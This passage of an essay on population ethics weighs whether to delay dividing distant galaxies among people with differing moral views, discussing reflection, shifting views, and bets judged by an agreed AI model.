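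Waiting suits some views better than others. As space expands, galaxies move out of reach, which totalists see as a loss while negative utilitarians often welcome it. Presentists need some resources while the people they care about are alive, but the timing of the distant galaxies' allocation matters little to them.

### Settling the ethics first

A more radical reason to wait is that the disagreement may soon be resolved. A superintelligent AI that could define suffering for the universal code could perhaps settle population ethics too. If it showed that one view was correct, an earlier division would have needlessly given most galaxies to people with mistaken views.

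The reply depends partly on what defining suffering involves. Which minds feel pain is largely a factual question, and an AI could answer it without learning how many happy lives make up for one miserable one. If anti-realism is true, that second question may have no answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Likewise, people may agree now only because they have done so little reflection. Future people could also redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would give them more ways to diverge.

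Even learning the correct answer might not change what people do with their galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After years of earnest reflection, the buyer might conclude that the partner's interests deserve no special weight, but few people would want to act on that conclusion now. Similarly, a presentist who learned that an idealised version of herself would be a totalist might not want to act on totalism.

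The agreement has to specify whether a share belongs to a person or to a view, because people may change their minds. In the earlier society of 1,000 people, 850 held a person-affecting view, 100 were totalists and 50 were suffering-focused. If 200 of the 850 became totalists and kept their equal shares, the totalists' combined share would rise from 10 to 30 per cent. If shares belonged to views, the 300 totalists would have to split the original 10 per cent, and the converts would lose their old shares. People would then have a reason to avoid arguments for other views, or to hide that one had convinced them.

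Parties who are unsure what they will learn from reflection could bet on it. Forethought describes a deal in which one person receives resources if the total view is roughly right and gives them up if it is not, because she would care much more about having resources in the first case. The two sides would agree in advance on an AI model to judge the outcome, the wording of the question, the date, and tests of the model's fairness and rigour. The model could also cancel the deal if it reached no conclusion, and it should reach none if anti-realism is true. The two sides would have to negotiate over which model to use, since AI systems with different training might reach different verdicts on population ethics.

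A whole society could use a similar arrangement by agreeing now on a division that would take effect only if people still disagreed after a set period of reflection. The division would insure each party against losing everything, and no galaxy would go to a view that everyone had abandoned by then. But a party that liked its share would gain by continuing to disagree. The 50 suffering-focused people could secure 5 per cent of the galaxies just by saying that no argument had persuaded them, and it would be hard to prove that they were lying.
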